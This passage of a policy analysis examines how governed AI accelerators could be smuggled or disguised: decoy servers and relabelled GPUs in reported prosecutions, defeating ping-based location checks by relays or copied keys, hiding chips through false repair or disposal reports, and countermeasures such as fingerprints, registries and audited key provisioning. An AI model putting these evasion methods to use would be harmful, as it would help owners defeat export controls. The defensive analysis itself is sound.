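Cloning is the least likely. Very few factories can make an advanced accelerator's dies, and anyone who could copy an H100 would have little need to smuggle one. Overproduction would also be hard to hide at so few factories, although an insider could sell units recorded as scrap. Reports of counterfeits didn't rise with chip sales in 2025, and Akhoundov suggests one possible reason is that AI components are harder to counterfeit because of their complexity and the controls on them. That may be right, but the buyer of a smuggled accelerator would be unlikely to report a bad one.

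The cheaper kinds of fraud are easier to repeat with AI accelerators. Dealers can remove accelerators from retired servers, clean them, and sell them with false paperwork about their age, origin or destination. An export ban creates a market similar to the one for discontinued parts, because buyers can't go to an authorised seller and have to trust a broker. A later section covers devices that report a false identity to a regulator.

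Defence counterfeiters print later dates on old chips, but dealers in AI accelerators could have a reason to do the opposite. If new accelerators required a compute licence, some buyers would pay extra for older ones whose firmware had no licence check. Dishonest dealers might then sell chips that need a licence as older, unrestricted ones. The buyer would discover the fraud as soon as the chip required a licence, but would find it hard to report to the police.

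Counterfeit supporting parts are a more ordinary danger. Programmable logic chips, which include FPGAs, were the type of part most often reported to ERAI in 2025, at more than 15% of all reported parts. If a governed accelerator used an FPGA as its licence meter and the part became scarce, as Nvidia's external root of trust did, a board maker might buy from brokers. An honest company could then end up with a meter that failed early or that someone had altered. The defence rules on approved sources would help because the board maker would want a genuine part.

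These measures would do much less to stop an owner who wants a modified accelerator. The defence system relies on the buyer to choose a reliable supplier, test the parts and report the bad ones, and section 818 gives contractors a financial reason to do so. But a company that has paid for an unlocked accelerator is the seller's accomplice, and the fraud harms the regulator, who never handles the chip. The traceability rule could still work if it applied to sellers. A manufacturer could require each distributor to account for every accelerator by serial number, and stop supplying any distributor that couldn't. Aksoy's customers could find him on Amazon, but new accelerators in large numbers have to come from a manufacturer, which knows whom it sold them to.

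## Passing ungoverned or missing AI chips off as governed

A manufacturer knows whom it sold an accelerator to, but a regulator also has to know whether the device it checks a year later is the same one. Owners can deceive the regulator about this in three ways:

- An ungoverned chip answers with a governed chip's identity, so the regulator counts it as governed while the owner uses it without limits.
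- A decoy fills the place of a governed chip that the owner has moved, usually to a country where it isn't allowed.
- A genuine governed chip stays where it should be, but the owner has removed its controls.

The ungoverned chip and the decoy are both impostor devices. Whether they pass depends on how the regulator checks:

| Check | Ungoverned chip with a copied identity | Non-working decoy | Genuine chip without its controls |
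|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Asking the device for its serial number | Passes if the owner can change the number it reports | Fails | Passes |
| Signed challenge | Passes only if the owner has the governed chip's key or relays the question to that chip | Fails | Passes, unless the signed report also reveals the altered firmware |
| Physical inspection | Fails if the inspector can recognise a different model | Passes if the inspector only counts boxes, fails if the inspector switches it on | Passes, unless the owner left a visible part such as an interposer |

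### The decoy servers

The best documented decoys appear in a US prosecution over Supermicro servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, unsealed on 19 March 2026, which charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw (a co-founder of Supermicro), Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang (a general manager in its Taiwan office) and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun (a broker). Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the company forwarded many of them to China in unmarked boxes. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

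According to the indictment, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers before Supermicro's compliance team came to inspect the real ones. The team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it had ordered.

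The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. Prosecutors say that the day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. Sun allegedly also answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, puts the number of counts at four. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the allegations against them remain unproven. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

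None of the dummies could have signed a challenge. An auditor would have exposed them by plugging in a few servers at random and requesting attestations. Even if only a tenth of the servers had been dummies, about 30 random picks would have had a 95% chance of including one. The Department of Justice doesn't say whether any inspector tried to turn one on.

An owner could object that servers in a warehouse have no power or cooling. This excuse becomes less plausible over time, because accelerators lose value quickly and few companies would leave thousands of them in boxes. Once the owner claims to be using the servers, the inspector can ask for electricity bills. If each server drew 10 kW, 2,107 of them would need about 21 MW, and a power draw that large is much harder to fake than a lease.

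### Relabelled GPUs and the latest smuggling cases

Smugglers can also use labels to make a restricted GPU look harmless. In a Texas case known as Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. Court documents quoted by The Wire China describe one order of 300 circuit boards carrying 2,400 GPUs for $55.6 million.

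People at US warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that doesn't exist, according to Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). The export papers listed the goods as "computer parts", according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. A signed challenge would have identified the GPUs, but a customs officer would have had to plug them into a server to run it.

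Labels become even less reliable when somebody moves a chip to another board, as factories that convert consumer graphics cards for data centres may do. The new board's serial number then doesn't identify the GPU soldered to it. A key stored in the GPU's fuses is better evidence because it moves with the chip.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These sums are a small fraction of the alleged $2.5 billion, but C4ADS counted only chips named in public records.

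In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers that contained Nvidia B300 chips. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure". EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China. In early October, US prosecutors charged a Californian man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. In November, the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need export licences unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States.

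None of these accounts mentions a stolen chip key or altered GPU firmware. Smugglers probably needed neither, because the inspectors they had to fool relied on paperwork and stickers. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how hard it would be to defeat a check that uses cryptographic signatures.

### What a fast reply proves

Ping-based location checks, in which landmark servers time a chip's reply, do require a signature. The signal has to travel both ways, so if the reply takes a time *t*, the distance *d* to the signer can be at most

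d = v × (t − t₀) ÷ 2,

where *v* is the signal's speed and *t₀* is the time the chip needs to sign. A cautious verifier sets *t₀* to zero, because a device that signs faster than expected could be further away than the formula suggests. A round trip of one millisecond then allows at most about 150 km at the speed of light, or 100 km in optical fibre.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, works through an example with a landmark in Osaka. A Japanese company has registered a chip in Tokyo, but may have resold it to a buyer in Shanghai. IAPS used real network delays and the speed of light in fibre. The last column repeats the calculation with the full speed of light:

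| Where the chip really is | One-way delay to Osaka | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

The Tokyo chip's reply rules out Shanghai, roughly 1,370 km from Osaka, under the fibre limit but not quite under the light-speed limit. The light-speed limit is safer because an owner might use a radio or laser link that is faster than fibre, but IAPS expects it to leave many chips unverified even though their owners are honest about their location, perhaps more than half. Landmarks closer to the chips would help. IAPS estimates that several dozen could cover the world, and that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

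A regulator can't conclude from a slow reply that a chip is in China, only that it might be. IAPS gives an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. Owners can also delay replies on purpose.

Location checks are also less reliable near borders. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland, so a chip there could answer a Polish landmark almost as quickly as a chip in Gdańsk. To avoid the detours of ordinary internet traffic, the owner might need a private fibre line, which IAPS estimates would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Attackers could also take over the landmarks. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of them shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km.

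Even a perfect measurement gives only the distance to whatever signed the reply. Suppose an owner moves a chip from Singapore to Shanghai and leaves a small computer behind to forward the challenges. The two cities are about 3,800 km apart, so forwarding adds at least 38 milliseconds in fibre, or 25 at the speed of light in a vacuum. A landmark in Singapore with a 10-millisecond limit would reject the reply. Relaying worked better for the borrowed GPU reports in the TEE.fail attack because nobody timed the answer.

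If the owner has copied the chip's private key, the small computer can sign the replies itself without forwarding anything. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an attacker with physical access might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. That would be slow and expensive for thousands of chips, but researchers extracted AMD's attestation keys much more cheaply. If the key were in a separate security chip on the board, the owner might only need to leave that chip behind, unless the GPU wouldn't work without it.

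A location check can't detect a company in a restricted country renting a chip over the internet, because the chip itself is where it should be. Hoefer's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* instead favors vetting customers, supervising resellers and monitoring cloud services, which would address remote use. But vetting relies on documents, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly used false documents to get their orders approved.

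### CSET's preference for pings backed by inspections

In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, which compares the main ways to verify a chip's location on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Its preferred option is a centralised ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It rates pings above other ways of locating a device remotely, as well as inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to post chips in for examination. Physical inspections are also feasible, but become less economical than pings as the number of chips grows.

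CSET would let companies try different methods at first, and the Commerce Department could then make the best ones compulsory. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent organisation would run the landmarks. A manufacturer would then not have to report its own customers, which might lose it sales.

CSET is more cautious about location checks than IAPS, which wanted the feature on chips as soon as possible. CSET expects the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. But it also finds significant shortcomings that limit the checks' effectiveness and net value, and believes these shortcomings have received too little attention.

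Most of the regulator's work could be following up on chips that miss a check. If a million chips report every week and 1% miss a check for innocent reasons, such as a repair or a network fault, the regulator would have 10,000 cases a week, far too many to inspect in person. It would have to focus on patterns, such as a whole cluster that never responds after delivery.

The alleged decoys also show that an inspection can be weaker than the ping it is meant to back up. An inspector should choose the servers, disconnect them from outside networks, and have each GPU sign a new random number. Disconnecting the servers prevents them from passing the request to a GPU elsewhere. A non-working replica would fail this test immediately, but another GPU of the same model with a copied key would still pass.

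### Telling GPUs apart by their timing

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences, which aren't stored in a fuse that an owner could copy. In their test, the GPU's processor blocks race to increase a shared counter, and each block records the number it finds when its turn comes. The order varies between GPUs, and the results of many rounds form a fingerprint. The verifier also sends a random number, called a seed, which changes the delays and the threads that take part, so an owner can't simply record one fingerprint and send it again.

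The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through a cloud service and ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For every GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory record and tried to match the other two. The closest record belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match of two runs, accuracy was 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

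*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) supports the basic idea with a different measurement. It mapped how long each processor block on an L40 GPU takes to read from the shared cache. The two L40s tested had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but their maps differed enough for a program to tell them apart every time. A test of two GPUs doesn't show that every L40 is distinguishable.

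Twenty-four GPUs is also a very small sample for a system that might have to cover a million. If the true accuracy were 98.5%, the bottom of the confidence interval, a million legitimate chips would produce about 15,000 mismatches in each round of checks. More runs per check might reduce that number.

Tee and Happel have yet to establish whether a fingerprint survives years of use, transport, restarts and changes in temperature. If it doesn't, an owner whose chip has aged could look like a smuggler. They also haven't ruled out that an attacker could imitate a chip. The owner could run the test with many seeds before moving the GPU, then try to build a model that predicts the GPU's responses to new seeds. Tee and Happel suggest keeping several tests in reserve, so that an attacker who can imitate the chip's responses to the known tests still risks failing the next one.

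Timing is a more immediate difficulty, because one run takes about 2.9 seconds and a location check depends on milliseconds. An attacker who made the test run 1% faster, perhaps by raising the GPU's clock speed, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel through fibre to a place 2,900 km away and back. The verifier could measure distance with a fast signed ping and check identity with a fingerprint, but a decoy with the stolen key could answer the ping and forward the fingerprint request to the real chip. Preventing this would require a much shorter or more predictable test.

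The factory would also have to measure each chip for every seed the regulator plans to use. At eight runs per seed, this would take about 12 hours per chip for five years of daily checks, or less than two hours for weekly checks.

A simpler kind of fingerprint can identify a GPU's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in arithmetic, which depend on the GPU's design and software. This could catch someone passing off a consumer graphics card as an H100, but not one H100 as another.

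### Keys, fingerprints and registries

A registry records each chip's identity, buyer and expected location. IAPS compares this to mobile networks, which check a phone's identification number against a list of stolen phones. But a phone is of little use without a network, while a smuggled accelerator can work for years without contacting anyone. As a step towards a registry, CNAS (2025) proposes requiring companies to notify the Commerce Department of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

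| | Stored key | Fingerprint | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What identifies the chip | A secret in its fuses | Small differences in its timing | A serial number or public key in a list |
| How an owner could cheat | Extract the key | Imitate the chip or forward the question to it | Give false details or keep the chip silent |
| What the regulator needs first | The matching public key | Measurements of the chip before the sale | An honest first entry and news of every resale |
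| Use so far | Built into Nvidia's data-centre GPUs | Small experiments | Common for phones, only proposed for AI chips |

A registry is most useful against copied identities, because it can flag an identity that appears twice. So, as with borrowed GPU reports, an owner would need a different governed chip's identity for each ungoverned chip.

It works less well against a decoy. An owner who has moved a chip to China can use a decoy to answer every check and keep the original off the regulator's network, so the identity appears only once. A compute licence wouldn't necessarily expose the original either, because the owner could request one licence in the chip's name and carry the file to China, as long as the decoy never requested a second.

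The registry also depends on the people who fill it in. In the Supermicro case, the first entry would have named the company in Southeast Asia as the user, because the order papers did. An insider at a manufacturer could create a similar false entry by recording a sale to a company that never received the chips.

A genuine chip without its controls can pass all three checks, since its key, timing and registry entry are correct. Attestation may reveal the altered firmware, but not if the owner has glitched the chip into accepting it and still issuing a valid report. An inspector could test the control directly by letting the licence expire and then running a job on the chip. If the job runs, the owner has removed the control. The visit would have to be unannounced, or the owner could restore the original firmware beforehand.

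## Trusted foundries and accredited suppliers

An inspector in a data centre can test whether a chip complies with its licence, but would struggle to find a hidden circuit or detect that a second device holds the same key. Supervising the factories could prevent some of these problems. The US military has tried this for more than twenty years through its Trusted Foundry programme, which accredits the companies that make its custom chips.

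### Why the programme began

By the early 2000s, chip production was moving to Asia. The Pentagon worried that a foreign factory could hide malicious circuits in chips or steal their designs. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy in 2003, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Pentagon and the NSA started the trusted foundry programme the next year through a contract with IBM.

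*Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), GAO's testimony to Congress, explains why the Pentagon chose a commercial supplier. An advanced chip plant cost several billion dollars to build and perhaps several billion more each year to run, while the military needed only small numbers of many different chips. IBM was the only US-based company that could supply the advanced chips. In 2006 the Pentagon opened its trusted foundry programme to makers of older types of chip, and one of its agencies, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), set the criteria for accrediting them.

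### What accreditation requires

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists eight kinds of work that the agency accredits, including design, mask making, fabrication, packaging, testing and the brokering of finished parts. A company's accreditation covers only the kinds of work named in it. For example, the Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists GlobalFoundries' Vermont plant as accredited to make masks and wafers but not to package chips. A customer who wants protection throughout production therefore needs an accredited company for every stage.

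NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a set of slides from a defence industry association, outlines the requirements:

- **People and sites:** both need government security clearances.
- **Records:** the company must document the chain of custody, meaning who held the chips at each point, and control changes to its designs and processes.
- **Audits:** the company audits itself, and outsiders audit it too.

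DMEA reviews each accreditation every year. Accreditation matters to industry because the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires custom chips for critical military systems to come from an accredited supplier, unless none is available and the head of the service or agency approves another source. The rule doesn't cover catalogue parts, which make up most of the chips in military equipment.

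DMEA had accredited 64 suppliers by August 2014. Chen and Shen report a DMEA list of 83 in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*. Only some accredited suppliers make wafers. In 2014, 15 of the 63 suppliers other than IBM did.

### Dependence on IBM

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the department had "no overall vision" of its future chip needs. Ten years later, Mak told Congress that the Pentagon's strategy covered tampering and leaks but not the risk of relying on one company. Contractors made little use of the other accredited suppliers, mainly because they didn't offer the same technology as IBM.

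IBM announced in October 2014 that it was leaving chip manufacturing, and in July 2015 it transferred its plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. Coleman (2023) reports in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them. GAO found no near-term alternative to these plants, so the Pentagon had to decide whether to trust the new owner or do without the chips.

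The U.S. government stayed with GlobalFoundries, signing a ten-year contract in September 2023 worth up to $3.1 billion, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* (2023). The most advanced process that DMEA had accredited by then was GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre one, and Coleman found no plan to accredit anything newer. TSMC makes the H100 with a 5-nanometre-class process (smaller numbers generally mean newer technology), so no accredited foundry could have produced it.

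### Checking the data instead of the people

A system of clearances relies on cleared people being honest. A panel of 27 experts led by Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, said this was reasonable to assume but impossible to prove. The panel also found that the Trusted Foundry programme mainly protects secrets. The programme relies on normal commercial practice to keep the chips free of tampering, but doesn't check that it does.

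The Pentagon's alternative is called microelectronics quantifiable assurance. Modern foundries already record how they treat each batch of wafers, because small variations can ruin chips. An independent analyst can search the same records for signs of tampering:

- An unexplained delay may have given someone time to alter a batch.
- A processing step that differed from the usual one may have changed the circuits.
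- More wafers than the customer ordered may mean that somebody was making extra chips to sell.

The idea came from a military GPS receiver chip that needed a more advanced process than any accredited plant offered. The designers left the military features out of the design, to be loaded after manufacture, so that a commercial foundry could make the chip without learning what they were. Getting permission took more than two years.

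The main argument for measured assurance is that it lets the Pentagon use the best commercial factories. The Senate Armed Services Committee thought it more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries. Pentagon officials replied that they couldn't plan a transition until the method had proved at least as protective as the existing one. The committee worried that this standard would be impossible to meet, since nobody can fully prove any security model, including the Pentagon's existing one.

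In a pilot project between 2021 and 2023, BAE and Raytheon designed three chips, which Intel and GlobalFoundries made. Both foundries gave the government the data it requested, most of which they already collected. But the formats varied, analysts had to do much of the work by hand, and licences restricted who could see some of the designs. The pilot tested only the lowest of three assurance levels and did not cover packaging.

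A more basic objection is that the factory itself supplies the evidence. A dishonest employee may be unable to change every record, but a company or government that controls the whole plant could falsify the data along with the chips. Coleman also rejects the word "quantifiable", because analysts can weigh evidence about a chip's security but can't measure the security itself. The panel concluded that the Pentagon needed both methods, using clearances to protect secrets and using data to look for tampering.

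Its estimates of where an adversary could most easily alter a custom chip are especially relevant to governed chips:

| Stage | Risk of alteration |
|---|---|
| Design | High |
| Checking the design | Medium to high |
| Mask making | Medium to low |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium to low |
| Packaging | High |
| Testing | High |
| Configuration and programming | High |

The panel therefore advised against prioritising extra security for masks and wafers. These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of real attacks, but they fit the earlier argument that bribing someone at the fuse-burning machine would be cheaper than adding a trojan.

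### Intel and the Secure Enclave

The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) made measured assurance official policy under the name "evidence-based assurance". Pentagon agencies can now use accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance, or another risk-based method that the agency's head approves. Agencies must still buy custom chips from an accredited supplier when one is available.

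The Pentagon has also paid for access to a leading-edge American factory. From 2021, a prototype programme called RAMP-C helped defence contractors and commercial companies design chips for Intel's 18A process. Nvidia was among the companies paid to run test chips, according to *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026). Intel says the completed programme leads into Secure Enclave, which is meant to produce advanced chips for the government in volume.

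Intel (2024) announced in September 2024 that it would receive up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave. A year later, the Trump administration made the award part of a government stake in Intel. According to I-Connect007's *Intel, Trump Administration Reach Historic Agreement to Accelerate American Technology*, the government's investment was $8.9 billion, including $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, and Intel must still deliver what it promised. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) reports that the government received 9.9% of the company.

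Intel signed its first outside customer for its 18A chip process only in November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Intel didn't name the customer. An American factory might therefore make the dies for a governed accelerator within a few years, but most of the high-risk stages in the panel's table come after the wafer leaves the factory.

### Sites that load keys into cards

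Makers of payment cards and SIM cards face a problem closer to that of governed-chip makers. Each card needs its own secret key, and a thief who copied the keys could make working duplicates. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the large card networks founded, publishes security requirements for sites that make payment cards. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs an accreditation scheme for SIM makers. Both organizations are less concerned with an employee's nationality than with whether one dishonest employee could breach security undetected.

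Such a site works roughly as follows:

1. Staff count the blank cards on arrival and lock them in a vault. Opening it takes two people.
2. The master keys stay inside tamper-resistant computers. When staff have to load a master key, each of them holds only part of it, so nobody knows the whole key.
3. A machine loads each card's own key and data, and a log records which card received them.
4. Staff count the good cards, rejects and leftover blanks after each stage.
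5. Two people destroy the rejects and sign a record of how many they destroyed.

At the end of a shift, the numbers have to satisfy

blanks received = good cards + destroyed rejects + remaining blanks.

Having two witnesses count the rejects at the shredder would catch the fraud described earlier, in which an insider at a packaging plant records 200 good accelerators as scrap. If the records show 5,200 rejects but the witnesses count only 5,000, someone has to explain the difference. To avoid this, the insider would need to bribe both witnesses or find 200 broken chips to destroy instead. Checking each reject's identity, as well as counting it, would make substitution harder.

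Keys can still be stolen after they leave an audited site. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents describing how British and American intelligence agencies had targeted the keys of Gemalto, a leading SIM maker. Gemalto accepted that an attack had probably happened in 2010 and 2011, but denied a massive theft and said the attackers had aimed to intercept keys in transit between suppliers and mobile operators. A mobile operator needs a copy of each SIM's secret key, so someone has to send it. A governed chip avoids this risk if it generates its own key, as suggested earlier.

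The card industry makes billions of cards a year, often for around a dollar each, so it can spend only cents per card on security. Accelerators sell in the millions for tens of thousands of dollars each. If supervising every key-loading line cost $50 million a year and the lines handled 5 million accelerators, it would add $10 to each, or about 0.03% of a $30,000 price. Cost is a weak argument against card-style controls on accelerators, although a delay at a busy test line could cost the manufacturer far more than the supervision itself.

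The card networks also have strong power over their suppliers, because a bank can't issue the networks' cards from a site that fails its audit. An AI regulator could get similar power by refusing to register or license accelerators from unaccredited sites.

### The steps a governed chip would need

The foundry itself would not be the first priority. Five later steps need more attention:

| Step | Where it takes place in 2026 | What an auditor should check |
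|---|---|---|
| Key and fuse provisioning | Chip test lines, mostly in Asia | Two-person control, correct fuses, and one registered identity per good chip |
| Packaging | Mainly Taiwan | Counts of dies and packages, and samples to take apart |
| Board assembly | Contract manufacturers in several countries | Where the flash memory, clocks and power parts came from |
| Repair and returns | Manufacturers' service centres, data centres and independent workshops | Who can pair new parts, and what happened to each replaced unit |
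| Disposal | Data centres and recyclers around the world | Witnessed destruction of each registered chip |

Provisioning is the best place to start because it involves relatively few sites and a mistake there can undermine every later check. Packaging is harder to bring under American supervision. According to Defense and Munitions, DMEA has accredited SkyWater's advanced packaging plant in Florida, but this was for defence work. Most AI accelerators are still packaged in Taiwan, and GAO reports that the Commerce Department has cancelled or paused awards from its programme to develop advanced packaging in the United States.

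For circuit boards, a regulator could build on a separate industry scheme. I-Connect007's *IPC Validation Services Introduces New QML Program* (2019) describes a certification for board designers, makers and assemblers, intended to fill gaps in the existing accreditation of trusted suppliers. Board makers buy parts from many other companies, and accrediting all of those companies would be unrealistic. The Pentagon has more than 200,000 suppliers, and GAO found that the government's main purchasing database gives little information about where their goods come from. Designing the accelerator so that fewer parts need to be trusted would make better use of auditors' time.

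Repairs give owners a way to hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Bank card makers mostly avoid this problem because banks simply replace broken cards. If 3,000 of an owner's 100,000 accelerators fail in a year and the owner reports 3,500 failures, 500 working chips can disappear from the register. To prevent this, the manufacturer could send a replacement only after receiving the old unit and checking its identity. Chips too damaged to produce a cryptographic signature would need some other identification, such as a mark inside the package.

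The same problem occurs at disposal. If a chip needs a licence to run, the regulator can refuse one to whoever recovers it from a recycler. But a chip subject only to location checks can keep working after its owner has reported it destroyed. Destroying the chip on site in front of a witness would be safer than accepting a recycler's certificate, because many discarded chips are resold as new.

Several parties would have to trust whoever accredited these sites. The exporting government would need to believe that every chip left the factory with its controls switched on. Manufacturers would need to know that auditors wouldn't pass trade secrets to competitors. Buyers would want assurance that nobody had added a back door, and the host country would have to let foreign auditors in. DMEA's current system would work poorly in Taiwan, because US security clearances generally go only to US citizens.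 Coleman's panel thought allied countries such as Taiwan and Japan could instead offer evidence-based checks on their commercial lines.

### Why a rival state would not accept the result

Accreditation by DMEA shows that the US government trusts a supplier, which does not reassure a Chinese buyer who fears that government. The NSA helped found the Trusted Foundry programme, and NSA documents describe secretly altering equipment bound for foreign customers. The US government also owns almost a tenth of Intel. Staff with US clearances might reliably keep Chinese agents out of a factory, but China could not tell whether those staff were also following secret orders from Washington.

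China couldn't solve this by accrediting the factory itself, because the United States would suspect that some chips were leaving without their controls. A neutral country could run the scheme, but both governments might pressure it, and few countries have enough people who understand advanced packaging.

Joint supervision would let each side watch for the fraud it fears most. At a provisioning line, American inspectors would check that no chip skipped the licence fuse, while Chinese inspectors would check that the machine loaded only the published code. Each side could keep its own count of good chips and rejects, and the machine could require approval from both before it burned the fuses, so that neither could quietly approve an exception.

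The inspectors would also be a risk, since they might steal manufacturing secrets or tamper with the machine. The factory could limit them to the provisioning room and give them readings from agreed instruments instead of full access to its data, but they would then see less of the rest of the plant, including the packaging line. Joint supervision would also not protect against a back door already in the design, unless both sides could study the design and compare it with the chips.

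Random selection can catch some of what the inspectors miss. Both sides have to be sure that the other didn't choose the units, and they can do this without a trusted third party. For a batch of *N* chips, each side picks a long random number and sends the other a hash of it. After both hashes have arrived, they reveal the numbers, *a* and *b*, and inspect the chip at position

(a + b) mod N.

The hashes stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so the choice is random as long as one side is honest. The two sides should keep the rest of the batch in joint custody until the tests are over, so that the factory can't replace it after the sample passes.

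Suppose a batch has 10,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, and 1% of them have been altered. As with counterfeits, a laboratory with a perfect test would need to examine about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. The tests would probably destroy those chips, at a cost of $9 million, or 3% of the batch's value. If only ten chips were altered, the laboratory would need to test about 2,600, worth $78 million, for the same chance of finding one.

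Sampling therefore suits the regulator better than the buyer. Ten unlocked accelerators in 10,000 make little difference to an export control, but ten spying implants could do serious damage if they reached a laboratory the attacker was targeting. The buyer could reduce that danger by choosing at random which chips go to which building, so that an attacker couldn't aim an altered chip at a particular target. Random assignment wouldn't help against a trojan in every chip. Even a small sample would contain such a trojan, but the testers would still have to recognise it.
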